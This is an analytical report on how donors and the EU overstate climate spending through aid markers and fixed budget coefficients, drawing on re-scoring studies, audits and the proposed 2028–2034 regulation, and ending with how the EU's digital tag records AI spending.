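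They first trained a language model on 4,757 of the scores that Weikmans and colleagues had assigned, until it could predict the researchers' score from a project's text with about 90 percent accuracy. They then ran it on 46,280 projects that France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States had marked for adaptation between 2010 and 2019. They counted a project as overtagged if the donor's score was higher than the model's, and 75 percent of the projects met that definition.

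On CARE's projects, however, the model flagged 54 percent and the experts only 22 percent. To carry the experts' judgement over to the whole database, Borst and colleagues used Bayes' theorem. Let W mean that the model flags a project and C that CARE's experts would. Then

P(C) = P(W) × P(C|W) / P(W|C)

where P(W) is the 75 percent from the whole database, P(C|W) is the chance that the experts agree when the model flags a project, and P(W|C) is the chance that the model agrees when the experts do. The last two come from CARE's sample. Their ratio, adjusted for the small number of projects, is 0.43, so the corrected rate is 0.75 × 0.43, or about 32 percent. The range of uncertainty runs from 20 to 48 percent.

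This is probably the best single estimate of overtagging in adaptation aid, but it is based on 117 projects and depends on the same ratio holding for every donor and year. It is also a share of projects, not of money. Borst and colleagues summarize it as about one in three adaptation projects being unrelated to adaptation. That slightly overstates the finding, because their count includes projects that were scored as principal but should have been scored as significant.

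The quality of the project descriptions affects any automated method. Japan's descriptions had a median length of 78 characters, against 315 for the other donors, which may explain part of Japan's high rate. In 2014 France used the same description for 36 entries, scoring half as significant and half as principal, so no method based on the text could have matched them all. When the researchers translated that year's French descriptions into English, the overtagging rate fell from 83 to 34 percent. The model also performed much worse on the significant score, which is the subject of most of the dispute, than on the other two.

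Bayramoglu, Neumann-Noel and Dequet (2023), in *Are international climate aid really climate-related?*, combined automated text analysis with hand-coding to re-score 63,195 projects that donors had marked for mitigation or adaptation between 2002 and 2018. They judged 48.6 percent not to be climate-related. The error rates for the individual markers were higher, at 67.8 percent for adaptation and 64.3 percent for mitigation, probably because some projects did concern the climate but had the wrong marker.

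| Study | Marked projects | Method | Judged overtagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts and colleagues | 7,771 (2000–06) | Sorting by title and description | 70% |
| Michaelowa and Michaelowa | 10,414 (1995–2008) | Keywords, then reading | 31%, or 59% with unclear cases |
| Junghans and Harmeling | 6,107 (2010) | Keywords, then reading | 65%, not counting principal scores that should be significant |
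| Weikmans and colleagues | 5,200 (2012) | Reading every description | 66%, or 75% with unclear cases, on the same basis |
| Bayramoglu and colleagues | 63,195 (2002–18) | Text analysis and hand-coding | 49% |
| Borst and colleagues | 46,280 (2010–19) | Language model | 75%, or 32% after correction |

The agreement among the higher figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost all of these studies used the same short descriptions and so miss whatever those descriptions leave out. The model that produced the 75 percent figure was also trained on the scores behind the 66 percent figure. Even so, an error rate of a third would be large for data that feed into international climate accounts.

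### Why donors overtag

One explanation is that officials confuse related aims. Weikmans and colleagues tested this by sorting the projects again. Their percentages add up to 100 without any genuine adaptation projects, so they must cover only the projects that didn't qualify as adaptation. Of these, 56 percent were environmental projects with no adaptation component, 14 percent were mitigation projects, 28 percent had nothing to do with climate or the environment, and 2 percent were impossible to classify. The first two groups, 70 percent in total, had aims close to adaptation. The Michaelowas found the same pattern in American data, where nearly every wildlife project had a climate marker. The OECD's instructions didn't help, because one version of the guidance for the mitigation marker used the word "adaptation" to explain the scores.

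Hurried scoring by people who don't know the subject might explain the other 28 percent and a film festival, which confusion doesn't. Junghans and Harmeling found that some donors had entered the same activity in two countries and scored it differently in each, as one did for Bolivia and Brazil. In a statistical analysis that also supports this explanation, Michaelowa and Michaelowa found less overtagging in countries with a more effective civil service.

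Careless officials should omit markers as often as they wrongly add them, but a government that wants to look active on climate change has a reason to overstate. Raising a project's score requires no extra spending, whereas funding another climate project means cutting something else. The Michaelowas tested whether politics affects scoring with data on about 557,000 projects from 21 donors between 1995 and 2007. Their main models estimate how likely a donor was to mark a project, given whether it really concerned mitigation or adaptation, and compare each donor with itself over time.

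When green parties' share of seats rose by one percentage point, the share of projects with a marker rose by about 0.1 points, whatever the projects contained. Donors marked only 1.6 percent of all projects, so a five-point rise in green seats would increase the number of marked projects by almost a third. A full change from a right-wing to a left-wing cabinet lowered the share of marked projects by between 0.5 and 1 point in most versions of the model. The Michaelowas interpret these results to mean that green voters reward high figures, while left-wing governments care enough about the climate to do the work and have less need to embellish.

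The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The effect of green seats was statistically significant in four of the six models and just missed significance in the other two. Survey data on public concern about global warming, a more direct measure of what voters want, showed no effect. The theory could also explain either more or less overtagging. The Michaelowas acknowledge that green voters might watch the figures more closely and so discourage overtagging, and that officials might inflate the figures to please an environmentally minded minister. The regressions do establish that the errors are not purely random.

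Bayramoglu and colleagues later ran a similar analysis at country level for 28 donors from 2002 to 2018. They found that economic, environmental and political factors all influenced miscoding, but the idea that governments overtag to win votes held only for the less wealthy donors. Pressure from abroad is a plausible explanation for overtagging by the richer ones. The promise of $100 billion a year, made after the Michaelowas' data end, gave governments a figure to reach whether or not their voters were paying attention.

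### Relabelling existing projects

A donor under pressure to report more climate aid can also change the scores of projects it is already funding. In *Coming Out in the Greenwash* (2020), the Center for Global Development, a think tank, looked for signs of this in mitigation aid by tracking three measures: the share of aid with a mitigation marker, the share in 11 plainly relevant sectors such as solar and wind power, and the share whose descriptions contained words such as "renewable" or "emissions". From 2010, the marked share rose from 7.8 to 13.2 percent, while the other two stayed flat or fell.

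Relabelling can make aid for mitigation appear to grow faster than it did, as with Japan's loans for a mass transit system in Bangkok. The project was described throughout as a way to relieve traffic congestion, but almost none of the money paid out between 2010 and 2012 had a mitigation marker, and all of it did between 2016 and 2018. Spending on the project rose by $417 million between the two periods, from $548 million to $965 million, but in the marker data it looks like $965 million of new mitigation aid. A railway does reduce emissions, so the later score may well be right, in which case the error is in the trend.

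Overtagged spending isn't always counted in full in official climate accounts. The Center for Global Development found that a British education programme in Pakistan was scored "significant" for mitigation, although neither its descriptions nor its business case mentioned mitigation. Britain, which estimates the climate share of each project separately, reported only about a tenth of the programme's 2017 spending to the UN.

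The most detailed study of relabelling, Wood and Leng's *Assessing Australia's allocation of climate adaptation aid* (2025), followed individual projects from year to year. The share of Australian aid projects scored as having adaptation as a significant objective rose from 6 percent in 2018 to 24 percent in 2019 and 56 percent in 2023, while the total aid budget did not grow to match. About 45 percent of the projects with a significant score in 2019 had been scored as unrelated to adaptation the year before. This figure is approximate because Australia changed its project numbers during the period, so the researchers had to match projects by name.

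One of the upgraded projects pays for transport in Papua New Guinea and has cost $229 million since the change. Australia by default counts 30 percent of spending on significant projects as climate finance, which would add about $69 million for this project, but the government doesn't publish the rate for each project. The project's description in the database covers governance, advice and financial oversight, and gives no sign that the project changed. A scheme to attract private investment to Fiji also got a higher score in 2019. Several aid workers told Wood and Leng that officials had asked them that year to look for existing projects with any possible link to climate change, but the researchers could not confirm this.

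Donors can reasonably answer that they now consider climate change in all their work, a practice known as mainstreaming. If planners redesign a school programme to cope with worse storms, a higher score may be correct even if the programme's name stays the same. The Center for Global Development accepts that its figures would look the same whether or not the higher scores were justified. The answer is hard to believe for Australia in 2019, because it would have had to redesign that many projects in a year. Wood and Leng add that a project must help people adapt to earn a significant score, so protecting the project itself from the climate is not enough.

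They also found that before 2019, projects in countries more vulnerable to climate change were, if anything, more likely to have a "significant" score. From 2019 the relationship reversed, and the predicted chance of a "significant" score was 55 percent in the least vulnerable countries and 40 percent in the most vulnerable. Genuine mainstreaming could conceivably produce this pattern, but it would be odd to prioritize the less vulnerable countries.

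Donors generally have come to rely more on the significant score. *Study highlights rise in 'climate finance' for non-climate projects* (Merrick, 2024) reported a calculation by Development Initiatives that bilateral climate finance from projects with a significant score rose from $0.67 billion in 2009 to $7.49 billion in 2021, while finance from principal projects only tripled. Part of the increase came from the introduction of the adaptation marker. The analysts said the significant projects, almost 40 percent of the 2021 total, "would have happened anyway". That is what the score means, so it isn't evidence that donors scored the projects wrongly. But the growth does mean that more of the total now depends on the score that re-scoring studies find least reliable.

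### Automated checks on descriptions

In 2013 the OECD's secretariat said it could review marker data in depth only occasionally and that quality depended essentially on donors' own checks. An internal OECD review (2020) named data quality as one of five areas for improving the markers. More than 150 governments and organisations now send the OECD data every year, and it checks the entries before publishing them.

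Some related statistical initiatives use AI to sort aid projects by subject. TOSSD, an international system for recording official support for sustainable development, has a model that reads project descriptions and suggests which of the UN's development targets they serve. Its designers propose using it to fill in missing entries and check those that donors have made. PARIS21, a partnership that promotes statistics in developing countries, used to find statistical projects by searching the OECD's database for keywords. It switched to language models in 2025, as it explains in *Identifying Funding towards Statistics*.

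Such models can find projects that older methods overlook. DEval, Germany's institute for evaluating development aid, used a model to search 25,000 project descriptions for those about the circular economy, meaning the reuse and recycling of materials (*Identifying a Portfolio Using Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The model found 1,116, compared with 172 identified by other means. Staff had refined the instructions until its classifications matched those of human coders at least 85 percent of the time. That standard is loose for a rare subject, because disagreement on 15 percent of 25,000 descriptions would affect 3,750 projects, more than three times as many as the model selected. Someone therefore still has to read the matches.

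An automated check also applies the standard of whoever scored its training examples. If the OECD used the model that Borst and colleagues built, it would query more than twice as many projects as CARE's experts would. The extra queries may not matter much if donors only have to supply a better description. The larger risk is that donors learn which words satisfy the check. Junghans and Harmeling anticipated this in 2012, when they asked for fuller descriptions but warned that they did not mean better-chosen keywords.

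Checking the text is a fair test of whether a donor has stated its aim, as the rules require, but it cannot show whether anyone changed the project to serve that aim. A reviewer needs the project documents to judge that, and Development Initiatives has proposed that donors link to them for every project above a certain value. Weikmans and colleagues would go further and have both the recipient country and an international committee confirm each donor's claim. An easier check would be to compare each entry with the previous year's and query any project whose score has gone up while its description has stayed the same. This would have caught the transport project in Papua New Guinea, provided Australia kept the same project number.

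## The EU's 0, 40 and 100 percent climate coefficients

The European Union tracks climate spending in its budget by giving each spending category a fixed coefficient of 0, 40 or 100 percent. The EU adapted this method from the OECD's Rio markers, but uses it to show that its budget has reached a numerical target.

In 2011 the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced that at least 20 percent of the 2014–2020 budget should go to climate action, and national leaders endorsed the target two years later. In June 2021 the Commission reported that it had met the target, with €216 billion of climate spending, or 20.1 percent of the budget. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, concluded in *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) that at least €72 billion of this should not have counted, which left about 13 percent.

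### Coefficients for categories instead of projects

The EU decides in advance how much of each category of spending counts as climate spending, whereas aid officials score projects individually. For example, the European Regional Development Fund pays for research, business support and low-carbon energy, among other things. EU law divides the fund's spending into categories of activity called intervention fields and gives each field a coefficient. National authorities choose the projects and report how much money went to each field. The Commission multiplies each amount by the field's coefficient and adds the results, so nobody has to judge whether a particular project had a climate aim.

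This saves a lot of work, which the Commission regards as the method's main advantage. It also gives the people running a project less room to improve its score. But a category can contain very different projects, and one wrong coefficient misstates all the spending in that category.

The EU also changed the test from what a donor intended to what a type of spending can be expected to achieve. In the Commission's current definition, 100 percent means an expected "substantial contribution" to climate goals, 40 percent a positive contribution that is more than marginal, and 0 percent a neutral effect. The scale has no value for spending that harms those goals. The labels can confuse readers who know the aid markers, because the auditors call the EU's 100 percent level "significant" and its 40 percent level "moderate", whereas "significant" is the lower of the two positive Rio scores.

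In 2014–2020 the EU applied its climate coefficients to larger units in some programmes than in others, and the largest amounts of money had the least detailed labels. The Commission assigned coefficients to single projects in its transport and energy infrastructure programme, to intervention fields in regional funding, to broad priorities in rural development, and to entire budget lines in direct payments to farmers.

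### What the auditors took out

The auditors kept the Commission's three coefficients and checked whether it had chosen the right one for each large item. They examined every programme that made up more than 2 percent of the reported total, using scientific studies, the Commission's evaluations and projects they had tested in other audits. Seven corrections account for nearly all of the €72 billion.

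| Spending | Counted by the Commission | Overstated | Coefficient after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farm payments | €17.5 billion | €17.5 billion | 0% |
| Farming in areas with natural constraints | €16.1 billion | €16.1 billion | 0% |
| Village renewal and local development | €11.6 billion | €11.6 billion | 0% |
| Environmental and climate measures on farms | €15.7 billion | €9.4 billion | 40% |
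| Organic farming | €7.5 billion | €4.5 billion | 40% |
| Rail | €15.3 billion | €9.2 billion | 40% |
| Electricity networks | €2.8 billion | €1.7 billion | 40% |

These add up to €70 billion. Another €1.5 billion was national money the Commission had included in the European Social Fund total, and €0.3 billion came from research projects with a weaker climate link than claimed. The first five rows are all agricultural and total €59.1 billion, more than 80 percent of the overstatement.

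The evidence behind the corrections varies. It is strong for village renewal and local development, which the Commission had counted at 40 percent. Of 17 village renewal projects the auditors had tested, two were linked to climate action and ten were local roads, which the auditors considered harmful to the climate. They found one climate-related project in a sample of 78 local development projects and one in another sample of 18.

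The EU gave payments to farmers in mountains and other difficult areas a coefficient of 100 percent because they belonged to a rural development priority for restoring and preserving ecosystems. Climate was not among that priority's stated objectives, so an official applying the OECD's test would probably have scored it 0. The payments stop people abandoning land, which can prevent wildfires, but they also keep livestock and crops on land that might otherwise return to forest.

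The right coefficient for organic farming is less clear. Converting a farm can reduce emissions and improve the soil, but lower yields may lead to more production elsewhere. The auditors lowered the coefficient from 100 to 40 percent, which cuts the amount counted by 60 percent. Because only three values are available, a reasonable disagreement about the size of a benefit can change the amount counted as climate spending by billions of euros. This is one reason the auditors call their own figures indicative.

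Still, €72 billion is probably too low. The auditors continued to count as climate spending €28 billion for "greening", the part of direct payments that rewards practices meant to benefit the climate and environment. The law on greening mentions climate objectives, so the payments complied with the Commission's method. But an evaluation published by the Commission described greening's effect on emissions as "highly uncertain, but probably low", and other studies found that it changed farming practices on only 2 to 5 percent of farmland. Without greening, the climate share of the budget would fall from about 13 to about 11 percent.

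### How a fifth of farm payments became 8 percent

The largest correction concerns the direct payments outside greening, which are mostly income support based on how much land a farmer has. The Commission argued that farmers who receive these payments must follow rules, known as cross-compliance, some of which help the climate, such as those on soil cover, erosion and organic matter. It did not claim that the payments themselves were climate policy.

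To put a number on this, the Commission treated 20 percent of the money as climate-relevant and applied the 40 percent coefficient to that part:

0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08

The payments therefore had a net coefficient of 8 percent. The amount counted was €17.5 billion, which implies payments of about €219 billion.

The 20 percent figure stood in for the penalty a farmer faces for breaking the rules. The auditors replied that actual penalties were well below 20 percent, that farmers often got only an early warning, and that small farmers were exempt. Member states could also write rules that matched what farmers already did, in which case the payments would change nothing.

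A more basic problem with the figure is that the size of a penalty doesn't measure how much of the payment buys a climate benefit, though it may reflect how seriously farmers take a rule. For example, a government could double the fine for ploughing at the wrong time of year without doubling the carbon in the soil.

The auditors' weakest argument is that a net contribution of 8 percent is insignificant and should count as zero. If good evidence showed that 8 percent of the money served the climate, counting 8 percent would be more accurate than rounding it down. But the Commission had no such evidence, and a small percentage of a very large budget line is a large amount. The €17.5 billion was more than the Commission counted for all the rail projects in its infrastructure programme.

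### Different coefficients for similar projects

The Commission counted rail projects at 100 percent when its infrastructure programme, the Connecting Europe Facility, paid for them, and at 40 percent when regional funds did. It counted electricity transmission at 100 percent in the infrastructure programme and 0 percent in regional funding. A country could thus change the EU's climate total by changing which fund paid for a power line.

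Neither the projects' purpose nor their effect on emissions clearly supports the higher figure for rail. Only 4 percent of the infrastructure programme's transport projects, by value, had sustainable and efficient transport as their main funding objective. Rail is one of the cleaner ways to travel, but building a line causes emissions that may take anywhere from five years to several decades to offset.

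EU law fixed the climate coefficients for regional funds in advance, but not those for the infrastructure programme. This allowed the Commission to recalculate the programme's climate contribution for 2014–2020 using the more generous coefficients designed for the period after 2020, which raised it from €11 billion to €21 billion.

That change appears to have decided whether the EU met its 20 percent target. Without the extra €10 billion, the Commission's total would have been about €206 billion, or 19.2 percent of the budget. The auditors don't make this calculation, and it uses rounded figures, but the shortfall is too large to be due to rounding. The Commission was reporting on its own target and could choose a coefficient after the money had been committed, though this doesn't prove that it changed the coefficients to reach the target.

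The auditors were less critical of regional funding. They cite a study for the European Parliament which found that the coefficients for this funding generally reflected its contribution to climate goals, although the auditors had doubts about biomass and gas projects. Detailed categories and coefficients written into law seem to have helped.

### Planned spending and harmful spending

Much of the €216 billion was money the EU had planned or committed but not spent. Projects run late and some never happen, and the Commission did not subtract unused amounts at the end of the period. For the Social Fund, however, the Commission did use actual spending. The fund's climate amount grew from €1.1 billion to €5.5 billion as national authorities flagged more projects than expected, though the €5.5 billion wrongly included €1.5 billion of national money.

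The scale also has no negative values for spending that harms the climate. The modelling studies that the auditors cite suggest that EU farming would emit 2.5 to 4.2 percent less greenhouse gas without direct payments, mainly because there would be fewer cattle. Some of that production would move abroad, so the global reduction would be smaller. The EU was counting part of these payments as climate spending even though they may raise emissions, and farm emissions had not fallen since 2010.

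The French green budget classed 1.7 percent of the central government's budget as unfavourable and 6.6 percent as favourable. The EU's method had no unfavourable score, so it could produce only a favourable share and a remainder. It also combined mitigation and adaptation, so nobody could tell how much of the budget went to each. Foreign aid was the exception, because the OECD requires donors to report the two separately.

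The Commission estimates the climate contribution of spending before the money goes out, which does not require measuring results. It had no system for checking afterwards how the spending affected the climate.

### The Commission's replies

The auditors had made many of these points before, and an annex to the 2022 audit lists the Commission's responses to their earlier recommendations. The Commission objected most often to the added burden. It refused to monitor how climate measures were carried out because this would create more work for member states, and it declined to separate mitigation from adaptation because it was unclear how much extra work that would involve.

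The Commission only partly accepted a request to correct the inflated coefficients in rural development. It argued that the method had to stay the same throughout the budget period for predictability and consistency. The principle is sensible, since a total means little if its definition keeps changing. But it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's decision to recalculate the infrastructure programme's figures using new coefficients, which nearly doubled the figures.

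The Commission's other answers are more convincing. The auditors wanted it to build the criteria of the EU taxonomy, a detailed legal list of what counts as a sustainable economic activity, into its tracking method. The Commission replied that the taxonomy changes over time, which would break the time series, and that member states were not required to supply the information needed to apply it. It also rejected annual estimates of how farm measures affect emissions, saying that other factors affect emissions too and that several years of data are necessary. It preferred periodic evaluations.

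The Commission agreed on other points. For instance, it promised to assess national farm plans to limit the risk that subsidies would maintain or increase emissions. In their 2022 audit, the auditors then asked the Commission to base the farm coefficients on scientific evidence by June 2026, and to identify spending that might harm the climate.

### The 30 percent target for 2021–2027

The EU raised the climate target to 30 percent for the current budget and gave individual programmes their own targets, such as 60 percent for the infrastructure programme and 35 percent for research. Its pandemic recovery fund had a target of 37 percent. The Commission adjusted some coefficients but kept the method. According to *Navigating crises and delivering results with the EU Budget in 2025*, 33 percent of the combined budget and recovery money supported climate objectives.

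The 33 percent is not comparable with the earlier 20.1 percent, partly because the current rules give direct farm payments a coefficient of 40 percent, while the 2014–2020 rules gave ordinary direct payments a net coefficient of 8 percent. The German Environment Agency's *Climate and environmental targeting of the new EU budget for 2028–2034 overestimated* (2026) points out that a more detailed study published by the Commission itself arrived at about 21 percent. Even that figure does not account for any harm the payments do.

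### One list of 543 fields

In July 2025 the European Commission proposed the Performance Regulation, a single system for the whole 2028–2034 budget. The *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would replace the separate rules of more than 50 programmes with one list of 543 intervention fields. Each field would have three coefficients, for mitigation, adaptation and the environment, each set at 0, 40 or 100 percent. Gender equality would keep a separate scale of scores.

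Most of the argument concerns the national and regional partnership plans, in which each member state would set out how it intends to use its EU money for farming, regional development and several other purposes. The process would have four steps:

1. A member state describes a measure in its plan and proposes at least one intervention field for it.
2. The Commission assesses the proposal.
3. The system looks up the field's three coefficients and takes the highest.
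4. The measure's budget, multiplied by that coefficient, counts towards the target.

Taking the highest coefficient avoids double counting, as it does in most donors' climate figures. But it also means that a field counts if any one of its three coefficients is above zero. Support for farmers in mountain areas has coefficients of 40, 40 and 100 percent, so all of it would count. New airport terminals have coefficients of 0, 40 and 0 percent, so they would count at 40 percent because of their supposed contribution to adaptation.

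The overall target would be at least 35 percent of the budget for climate and environment together. This may not be an increase, because the current 30 percent target covers climate alone. The EU has a separate aim of spending 10 percent on biodiversity in 2026 and 2027, and some spending counts towards both. Together, the two aims would require 30 percent of the budget if all the biodiversity spending also helped the climate, and 40 percent if none of it did.

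The new target would also exclude defence and security spending from the base. If that spending were €200 billion of a €2 trillion budget, the target would be 35 percent of €1.8 trillion, which is €630 billion, or 31.5 percent of the whole budget.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2025) set separate programme targets: 43 percent for the national and regional plans and for a new competitiveness fund, 70 percent for the infrastructure programme, 40 percent for research, and 30 percent for foreign policy and aid. The Commission could change these targets during the period if programmes did better or worse than expected, and it could also amend the list of fields. Those powers would let it correct a bad coefficient quickly, but also relax the rules when a target was likely to be missed.

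### The Court's opinions on the proposal

In *Opinion 10/2026* (2026), adopted in February, the European Court of Auditors welcomed part of the proposal, saying that one list for every programme should make tracking more consistent. That would address the problem of similar railways having different coefficients. The proposal also separates mitigation from adaptation, which the Commission had earlier refused to do.

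The auditors still thought some coefficients were too high. For example, cross-border energy infrastructure would count at 100 percent, while the auditors stood by the 40 percent they had given electricity networks in 2022. They also found that many fields were so vague that member states could put completely different measures in the same field, and that some fields overlap. If a measure can have several fields, it may be unclear how much of its money belongs to each. A €100 million measure with one field at 100 percent and another at 0 could count for anything between nothing and €100 million until someone divided its budget between the two fields.

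The proposal would mostly track commitments, so plans would still count as spending, and this problem might become harder to fix. In a companion opinion on the fund behind the national plans, the European Court of Auditors pointed out that the EU would pay member states for reaching agreed milestones without requiring them to report what each project cost. Auditors might therefore lack the data to replace planned climate amounts with actual ones later. Results would also be difficult to check, because 134 of the 543 fields have no indicator for them.

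The main argument for the new system is that it is simpler, since it would cut performance indicators from more than 5,000 to about 900. But *Budget expenditure tracking and performance framework* (D'Alfonso, Mileusnic and Peters, 2026), a summary for the European Parliament, relays the auditors' warning that the work for national and regional authorities and for recipients may stay the same or grow. Parliament had also wanted competitiveness and crisis preparedness included among the budget-wide priorities, but the Commission left them out.

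### One budget line and a quarter of the target

The most detailed published estimate of how much the proposed coefficients could overstate comes from the German Environment Agency. In a February 2026 paper, the agency identified seven fields or groups of fields whose coefficients it considered obviously unjustified. It calculated that these could account for about 38 percent of the spending needed to meet the 43 percent target for the national and regional plans.

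| Field or group | Mitigation / adaptation / environment | Assumed budget | Counted | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income support for farmers | 40 / 40 / 40 | €189.5 billion | €75.8 billion | 22.5% |
| Support for livestock farming | 0 / 40 / 40 | €14.5 billion | €5.8 billion | 1.7% |
| Farmers in mountain areas | 40 / 40 / 100 | €9.9 billion | €9.9 billion | 2.9% |
| Critical raw materials | 40 / 0 / 0 | €22.65 billion | €9.06 billion | 2.7% |
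| Military mobility | 40 / 40 / 40 | €22.65 billion | €9.06 billion | 2.7% |
| Air transport (four fields) | varies, highest 40 | €22.65 billion | €9.06 billion | 2.7% |
| Roads (three fields) | varies, highest 40 | €22.65 billion | €9.06 billion | 2.7% |

Income support for farmers supplies well over half of the 38 percent. The agency puts the target for the plans at €336.65 billion, so the calculation is

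189.5 × 0.40 = 75.8

75.8 ÷ 336.65 = 22.5 percent

Without that coefficient, governments would have to find another €75.8 billion of spending in fields with a 100 percent coefficient to reach the same total. The coefficient is also very close to the target. A hypothetical plan that spent 95 percent on farm income support and 5 percent on a 100 percent field would score 43 percent.

The payments would have few climate conditions. Farmers would have to meet general minimum standards, which member states would define in their plans. The agency expects these standards to be weaker than the current ones.

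The €189.5 billion is the midpoint of an estimated range from €133 billion to €246 billion. The following table shows the share of the target that farm income support would fill at three budgets and three coefficients: the proposed 40 percent, the 21 percent from the Commission's study of direct payments, and the 8 percent used for ordinary payments in 2014–2020.

| Budget for farm income support | 40% | 21% | 8% |
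|---|---|---|---|
| €133 billion | 15.8% | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| €189.5 billion | 22.5% | 11.8% | 4.5% |
| €246 billion | 29.2% | 15.3% | 5.8% |

The choice of coefficient matters more than the uncertainty about the budget. At the proposed coefficient, the lowest budget would fill more of the target than the highest would at 21 percent.

The rest of the 38 percent is less well supported. No budgets exist yet for raw materials, military mobility, air transport and roads, so the agency assumed that each would get 5 percent of the plans' money, or €22.65 billion. That implies a total of €453 billion. But if €336.65 billion is 43 percent of the plans' budget, the total must be about €783 billion, and 5 percent of that is about €39 billion. The €453 billion may cover only part of the plans, perhaps regional policy, although the agency describes it as the whole.

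Using the larger base throughout would raise the four groups' share of the target from 10.8 to 18.6 percent, and the overall result from 38 to about 46 percent. Keeping the agency's amounts would leave the result at 38 percent, but each group would have about 2.9 percent of the plans' money instead of 5 percent. Both are scenarios rather than forecasts. The agency's extended version adds five more areas, including tourism and nuclear energy, at 5 percent each and reaches 51.5 percent of the target. Read literally, this version gives nine groups 45 percent of the plans' budget in addition to the farm payments, which seems unlikely.

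The three farming items are better founded and alone come to about 27 percent of the target. One of them, the €9.9 billion for mountain areas, may even be too low, because it appears to carry over the amount for the five years from 2023 to 2027, whereas the new budget lasts seven.

The agency's 38 percent figure is also calculated as if none of this spending helped the climate or environment. That may be fair for airport terminals, but the Commission's study suggests that direct payments do contribute something. The figure is best read as the share of the target that governments could meet with spending that has no proven benefit. It is uncertain whether military mobility would count at all, because the proposal excludes defence from the base of the overall 35 percent target but gives military mobility positive coefficients.

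Among other reforms, the agency proposes using the average of the three coefficients instead of the highest. This would lower the coefficient for critical raw materials from 40 percent to about 13 percent, and reduce the 38 percent across the seven groups to between 31 and 33 percent. It would not change the coefficient for farm income support, where all three are 40 percent. It would also penalise spending that contributes fully to only one objective, since a field with 100 percent for mitigation and 0 for the other two would count at only 33 percent.

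A more promising suggestion is to correct the farm coefficient directly, or to count only the parts of the payments that go beyond minimum standards and have a demonstrable benefit. The agency also wants a short justification for every coefficient, which the proposal lacks. Writing these for 543 fields would take a modest amount of work and would let outsiders challenge a coefficient before governments start to rely on it.

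### Where the negotiations stand

The EU has not yet adopted any of this. In June 2026, the tracker BILL's *Budget expenditure tracking and performance framework* listed the Performance Regulation as still at its first reading in the European Parliament. The regulation is part of a larger dispute over the size of the 2028–2034 budget. In November António Costa, who chairs the summits of EU leaders, suggested a compromise that would cut the Commission's overall proposal by 10 percent, according to The New Union Post's *Costa's 2028-2034 MFF nego box further cuts Global Europe* (2026).

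The leaders met on 26 and 27 November but did not settle the matter. Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) described serious doubt about a deal by the end of the year, and Europa Press' *Los líderes de la UE retomarán en diciembre la negociación del presupuesto* (2026) reported that talks would resume at a summit on 17 and 18 December.

Budget cuts could make the percentage targets easier or harder to reach only if they fell unevenly across spending fields. If the national and regional plans shrank by 10 percent while farm income support kept its €189.5 billion, it would meet 25 percent of the plans' climate and environment target instead of 22.5 percent.

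## The EU's digital tag and what it records about AI

The closest thing to an existing tag on AI spending is probably the digital tag in the EU's pandemic recovery fund, the Recovery and Resilience Facility. The fund gave member states grants and loans for plans of reforms and investments, which they had to complete by 31 August 2026. Besides meeting the fund's climate target, each plan had to put at least 20 percent of its money towards digital aims, and the digital tag was used to check this. The tag covers AI along with broadband, online public services and much else, so it gives a total for digital spending but no separate total for AI.

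### How the tag works

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/241* (2021) sets the rules for the digital tag. Its Annex VII lists types of digital spending, each with a fixed coefficient, as in the EU's climate tracking. Governments applied these coefficients to the estimated cost of each measure, and the European Commission checked the total when it assessed each government's plan.

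The European Court of Auditors' *Facilité pour la reprise et la résilience et soutien à la transition* (2025), an audit of the fund's digital spending, counts 44 types on the list. Of these, 33 have a coefficient of 100 percent and 11 have one of 40 percent. The lower coefficient applies mainly to general business support, such as start-up incubators, which qualifies only if it has a digital focus.

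Governments could apply the method by analogy to measures that fitted none of the listed types. They could also raise an investment's coefficient if a reform in the same plan increased its effect on digital aims. The regulation allows the same for climate spending, but it limits the extra amount to 3 percent of the plan's money and requires the Commission's agreement, conditions it does not set for digital spending.

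The 40 percent coefficient matters much less here than in climate tracking. In December 2023 the tagged total was €149.7 billion, and only 6 percent of it, about €9 billion, came from types of spending counted at 40 percent. The full budgets behind that €9 billion were about €22.5 billion (9 ÷ 0.40). The tagged total would have been about €163 billion with those budgets counted in full and about €141 billion with them left out. It therefore depends mostly on which measures governments classed as digital.

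### Where AI fits in the list

The full list, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Methodology for digital tagging under the Facility*, mentions AI twice. Several other types could include AI without naming it. These are the main ones, all with a coefficient of 100 percent:

| Code | Type of spending | Mention of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 011 | Government IT systems and online services | In a footnote: AI for public services and decision-making |
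| 021ter | Specialist support centres for public bodies and businesses | As an example: AI testing and experimentation facilities |
| 009bis | Digital research and innovation | None |
| 021quater | Advanced technologies, including supercomputing, quantum computing, chips and cloud services | None |
| 055, 055bis | Data centres, large-scale computing and other IT infrastructure | None |
| 021quinquies | Cybersecurity | None |
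| 010, 010bis | Digital technology for small and large companies | None |

No type separates safety work from building or using AI. The type that includes testing facilities comes closest, but it also covers supercomputing centres and blockchain services. Money for a testing facility would count the same way whether its staff tested that a product was safe or only that it worked. The cybersecurity type could cover protecting an AI model from theft, but it also covers a hospital's firewall.

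Suppose a government gives two universities €5 million each, one to train a more capable language model and the other to look for ways to detect when a model deceives its users. Both grants are digital research, so the tag records €10 million of digital spending without distinguishing between them. If an official wrongly entered the second grant under cybersecurity, the digital total would stay the same. The mistake would usually go unnoticed, and neither the government nor the Commission would have much reason to correct it.

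Two other rules in the regulation deal with harm, but neither fills this gap. The principle of "do no significant harm", which every measure had to respect, concerns only environmental objectives. For investments in digital capacities and connectivity, governments also had to include a security self-assessment "where appropriate", identifying any security issues and how they would address them. Such an assessment could mention an insecure AI system, but it is a text in the plan and doesn't show how much money goes to making the system secure.

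Outsiders can trace how the European Commission classified individual measures. For example, its *Updated climate tracking and digital tagging of the Recovery and Resilience Plan* (2025) lists the types and coefficients for the French plan. But to get a total for AI, they would have to read the descriptions of the measures and estimate the AI share of each.

### Two French measures

One measure in the French plan was a €500 million upgrade of government IT. It had two parts: better equipment for civil servants to work digitally, and a larger programme of "digital innovation and transformation" with three quarters of the money. The description best fits the type for government IT systems and online services, which has a coefficient of 100 percent:

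€500 million × 1.00 = €500 million

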